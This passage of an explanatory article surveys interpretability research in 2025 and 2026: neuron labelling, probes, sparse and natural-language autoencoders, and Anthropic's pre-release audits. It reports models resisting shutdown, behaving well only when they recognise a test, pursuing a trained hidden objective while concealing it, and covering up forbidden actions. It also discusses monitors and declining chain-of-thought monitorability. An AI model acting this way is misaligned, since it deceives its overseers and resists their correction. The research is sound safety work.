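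Cammarata calls the essay a "working hypothesis". He works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability and benefits from good news about it. OpenAI had recently held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

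### Testing the claim

A description of a neuron is more convincing if someone can use it to predict what the neuron will do. Goodfire's researchers tried this in a second paper on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which processes each token (a word or part of a word) with only some of its blocks of neurons, called experts. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, so the automation that Olah had kept as a fallback was now central to the method.

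Another model, given a description of a neuron, could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a random passage is unlikely to resemble what the neuron detects. Two other results are more impressive. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description, they reversed 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, much as feature visualization had done with images.

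These results apply best to strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found contribute most to the model's predictions. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

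A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, asked whether this holds as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for its error to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In all four families of models that were not mixture-of-experts models, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

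| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

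The number of neurons needed to explain a token grows more slowly than the model, which gives some support to Olah's hope that his approach would still work on large models. But an explanation of a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would still have to account for 286,000 neurons. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90 per cent estimate but plans to do so next.

Researchers at Anthropic found partial support for Cammarata by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed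 two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that the neurons involved in a fact tend to represent related concepts, but that facts are usually spread over many neurons, so knowing what each neuron does is only a start on explaining how the model recalls a fact.

Other researchers were less impressed. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, whose earlier work Olah had cited as encouraging, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. testingthewaters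 (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows how well the methods work on models with secret designs.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. A person can know what nearly every part of a machine does and still be unable to predict what the machine will do. Labels for neurons could give researchers the variable names that Olah wanted in 2021, but the researchers would still have to work out how the program works.

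### Learning from AlphaZero

The best evidence for microscope AI comes from chess and does not depend on understanding a whole model. Been Kim of Google DeepMind and her colleagues searched the inner workings of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play far better than any person, for concepts unfamiliar to human players. They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters. The grandmasters studied positions that illustrated a concept, along with the moves AlphaZero would choose, but with no explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles.

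The grandmasters did better on the puzzles after the lessons, and their comments suggested that they had understood some of the ideas behind the moves, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). It was hard to tell how complete that understanding was. The study had only four players, and chess is a favourable case because a player can check an idea by playing it out. Even so, the study goes further than Olah's lessons in classifying dogs, since the pupils were among the best chess players in the world.

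Physics may be harder. According to Newsroom America, Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions fairly soon that no physicist can understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", but thinks tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

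## From full understanding to safety checks, 2025 to 2026

Kim and her colleagues taught grandmasters something new without understanding most of what AlphaZero computes. During 2025 and 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic came to rely on the same kind of partial understanding for safety. Both continued some basic research, but they shifted their main effort from the first of Olah's four outcomes, understanding everything, to catching and explaining particular problems.

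### Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. The researchers judged each new design by how few features it needed and how closely it rebuilt the activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much error was tolerable or what a better score would let anyone do. The team therefore compared autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks and published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*.

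One task was to recognise harmful prompts. The simple method was a linear probe. Researchers record the activations x for prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that, as far as possible, only the harmful prompts give

w·x + b > 0

The rival probe used the same formula but replaced x with the strengths of a few autoencoder features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the Google DeepMind team had expected this probe to cope better with prompts unlike its training examples, because people could understand what it was responding to, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget things.

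According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with Nanda, probes identified harmful requests with 99.9 per cent accuracy, even when the requests contained tricks that got past the model's usual refusals. The probes are cheap enough to run on every request, whereas using another language model as the monitor might cost 100 times as much. The autoencoders for one family of models, Gemma 2, had taken 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as GPT-3.

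A probe that is 99.9 per cent accurate can still raise many false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the probe errs on 0.1 per cent of both harmful and harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would catch nearly all of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Such a probe is better suited to selecting requests for closer review than to blocking them by itself.

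Probes also work only for problems that somebody has already thought of and can illustrate with examples. Nanda's team still considered autoencoders good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that represent whether a model has any information about a particular person. The team cut back its work on autoencoders because this benefit did not justify the effort the field was putting into them.

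### Nanda's judgement and the pragmatic strategy

Wiblin interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in July 2025, almost four years after the episodes with Olah. In Wiblin's words, Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy systems at or above human level. He has gone from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

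Even if researchers understood 90 per cent of a model, they could miss deception in the rest. Nanda does not expect any other kind of safety research to guarantee safety either, so he would combine several imperfect safeguards and hope that each catches what the others miss. How much this helps depends on how often the safeguards fail on the same systems. Three checks that each miss 20 per cent of dangerous systems would together miss 0.8 per cent if their failures were independent, but 20 per cent if all three missed the same systems.

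Nanda also described a case in which his team had not needed interpretability tools. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had shown models resisting shutdown while working through maths problems. Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer, and found that they were treating shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the task. The resistance disappeared when the prompt stated that another AI would finish the task. Nanda called it very convenient that models reason in English, but warned that this could easily change.

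On 1 December 2025 the team set out a strategy along these lines. Researchers should pick an intermediate goal that would help make AGI safe, then find a "proxy task", a test on current models that shows whether they are getting closer to it. They should try the simplest methods first. Google DeepMind was disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, including its own, and saw several obstacles:

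- The reconstruction errors of autoencoders showed no sign of going away.
- Features may be spread across several layers.
- Networks can compensate when researchers switch off a part, which muddles the experiment.
- The newest models reach their answers through long chains of thought and the use of outside tools, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of the computation.

The team's favourite example came from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, largely because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved especially well in them. Anthropic's researchers took two contrasting prompts and subtracted the activations for one from those for the other, which gave them a direction v for "this is a test". They then shifted the model's activations away from it:

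x → x − αv

Here α sets the size of the shift. Misaligned behaviour reappeared about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers had found a fault in a safety test with very little understanding of the model, and autoencoder features had worked no better than this one subtraction. The 8 per cent figure is informative only if the shift made the model stop treating the scenario as a test, rather than simply making it behave worse. Google DeepMind regards distinguishing these two effects as a core difficulty of such experiments.

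### The case for the ambitious aim

Google DeepMind calls full reverse engineering one bet among several. The best argument for putting more effort into it is that proxy tasks can measure progress only on problems people already know how to define. Olah wanted to understand everything because the worst problems might be ones nobody had thought of. Basic research also tends to be useful in ways the researchers could not have predicted. For example, early research on the magnetism of atomic nuclei later led to MRI scanners.

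Success on current models may also be a poor guide to later ones. Google DeepMind itself warns that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching only explicit admissions, then fail on strategic deception. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (evhub, 2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. If the most serious problems have not appeared yet, no proxy task can test for them directly.

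One obstacle on Google DeepMind's list, the errors autoencoders introduce, may also be smaller than it looked. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable as they are, researchers can do without autoencoders. His findings do not make it easier to follow a model through hours of work with outside tools. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work full time on the ambitious approach and lists Olah among the researchers involved. The arguments for the approach are good reasons to keep such a group working on it, but not to delay other safety research until it succeeds.

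Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target between the two positions. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He argued that people who cannot see how a model works cannot rule out harmful behaviour and struggle to find evidence that would persuade others of the danger. His target is closest to Olah's third outcome because it allows some problems to go undetected. Showing that a method is reliable requires measuring how often it fails, and the way to do that is a larger version of the auditing game that Olah's team played at OpenAI.

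### The search for a hidden objective

Anthropic had published an experiment of this kind a month earlier. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the secret aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. A reward model grades a language model's answers during training, and it can wrongly favor some kinds of answers.

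The researchers first trained the model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 such preferences. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that include chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why. The model also acted on preferences that this second stage left out, which suggests that it had learned the general aim as well as the individual habits.

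Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. Three could examine its internals and search its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the aim.

In his summary, Wiblin credits the success to sparse autoencoders. The winners had both the autoencoders and the training data, so the contest cannot show how much the autoencoders contributed. Later evidence suggests that the data mattered a great deal. When AI agents repeated the audit, they succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained without them (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The autoencoder may therefore have been mainly an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents. Such a search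 is still useful to a company checking its own model, but less so if the model has picked up an aim that no document describes.

### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that could find such an aim without the documents. Their natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary English instead of a fixed list of features. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study:

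1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record its activations h at one layer, for one token.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own estimate of the activations, ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that bring ĥ close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer still.

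The quality of the reconstruction is

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. The researchers' autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense. In some early runs the score rose even as the text became garbled, because the reconstructor could still decode it. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. This kept the descriptions readable, but it also biased them toward preconceived ideas of what a model's thoughts look like.

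### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

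In another case, the model had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that, and an analysis of its features also showed the advance calculation. The descriptions referred to deception only at the moment the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

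The audit also checked whether the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model discovers that Kyle, an engineer who plans to replace it, is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and in the transcript the researchers describe, its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the descriptions included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

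To see how common this was, the researchers took 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any token's description referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses were aware by this measure. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing. The measure moved in the expected direction when the researchers shifted the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, and it generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic.

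It is better for comparing evaluations than for judging how often a model really suspects a test. If each description has a small chance q of wrongly referring to one, and the errors are independent, the chance of counting a response as aware by mistake is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

This is about 5 per cent if q is one in a thousand, and about 40 per cent if q is one in a hundred. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations, so errors are probably rare on such text, though they could be more common on text that resembles a test. The method also missed some real suspicion on the blackmail evaluation, where it found less awareness than the model expressed in writing, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

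The researchers then gave AI agents the hidden-objective model from 2025. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the secret aim without the training data, even though nobody had trained the autoencoder on the invented documents. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. This is stronger evidence than the 2025 contest, because the agents could not have succeeded by searching for the documents. But the researchers had chosen a layer where earlier work had found a feature for the aim, and auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read. At a later layer, the descriptions included some of the model's odd preferences but not what connected them.

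### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. Given a passage about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, a description might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The name is wrong, but it points the reconstructor towards Korean history and so improves the score. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim generally worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but false claims on a related subject helped too. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved.

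The researchers also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning. A subtler problem is that the verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could draw a sensible conclusion from the activations even if the original model never drew it.

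Researchers cannot check a claim about what the model was thinking by reading the text, as they can with a claim about the text itself. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* makes the same point about descriptions that look absurd. If the text is a baking recipe and the description is about dogs, the description is probably wrong, but researchers cannot rule out that the network was computing something related to dogs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens. They use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test by other means.

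All this falls short of Amodei's target, with 2027 less than a month away. Natural language autoencoders have found problems that people missed, but one success on a model with a planted aim does not show how many problems of other kinds they would catch. They also take too much compute to run on everything a model does. Describing every token of even a single transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

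### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic published Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts work together. Over the previous year it had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research into how models think and how they generalise from their training.

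One reason for the change is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do, and somebody has to find out why and explain it to the public. Lindsey's team has recently put a lot of work into such investigations, including Anthropic's assessment of an incident in cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. A transcript records what a model did, but investigators often also need to know what it was "thinking" or what in its situation drove the decision.

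Lindsey also worries that models' written reasoning is becoming a less useful guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In 2025 Nanda's team could explain why models resisted shutdown just by reading what the models wrote. If reading what models write stops working, inspecting activations becomes more urgent, even though the tools for it are imperfect.

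Lindsey's remaining reason is that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team therefore wants to predict how a given kind of training will affect a model in situations the training did not cover.
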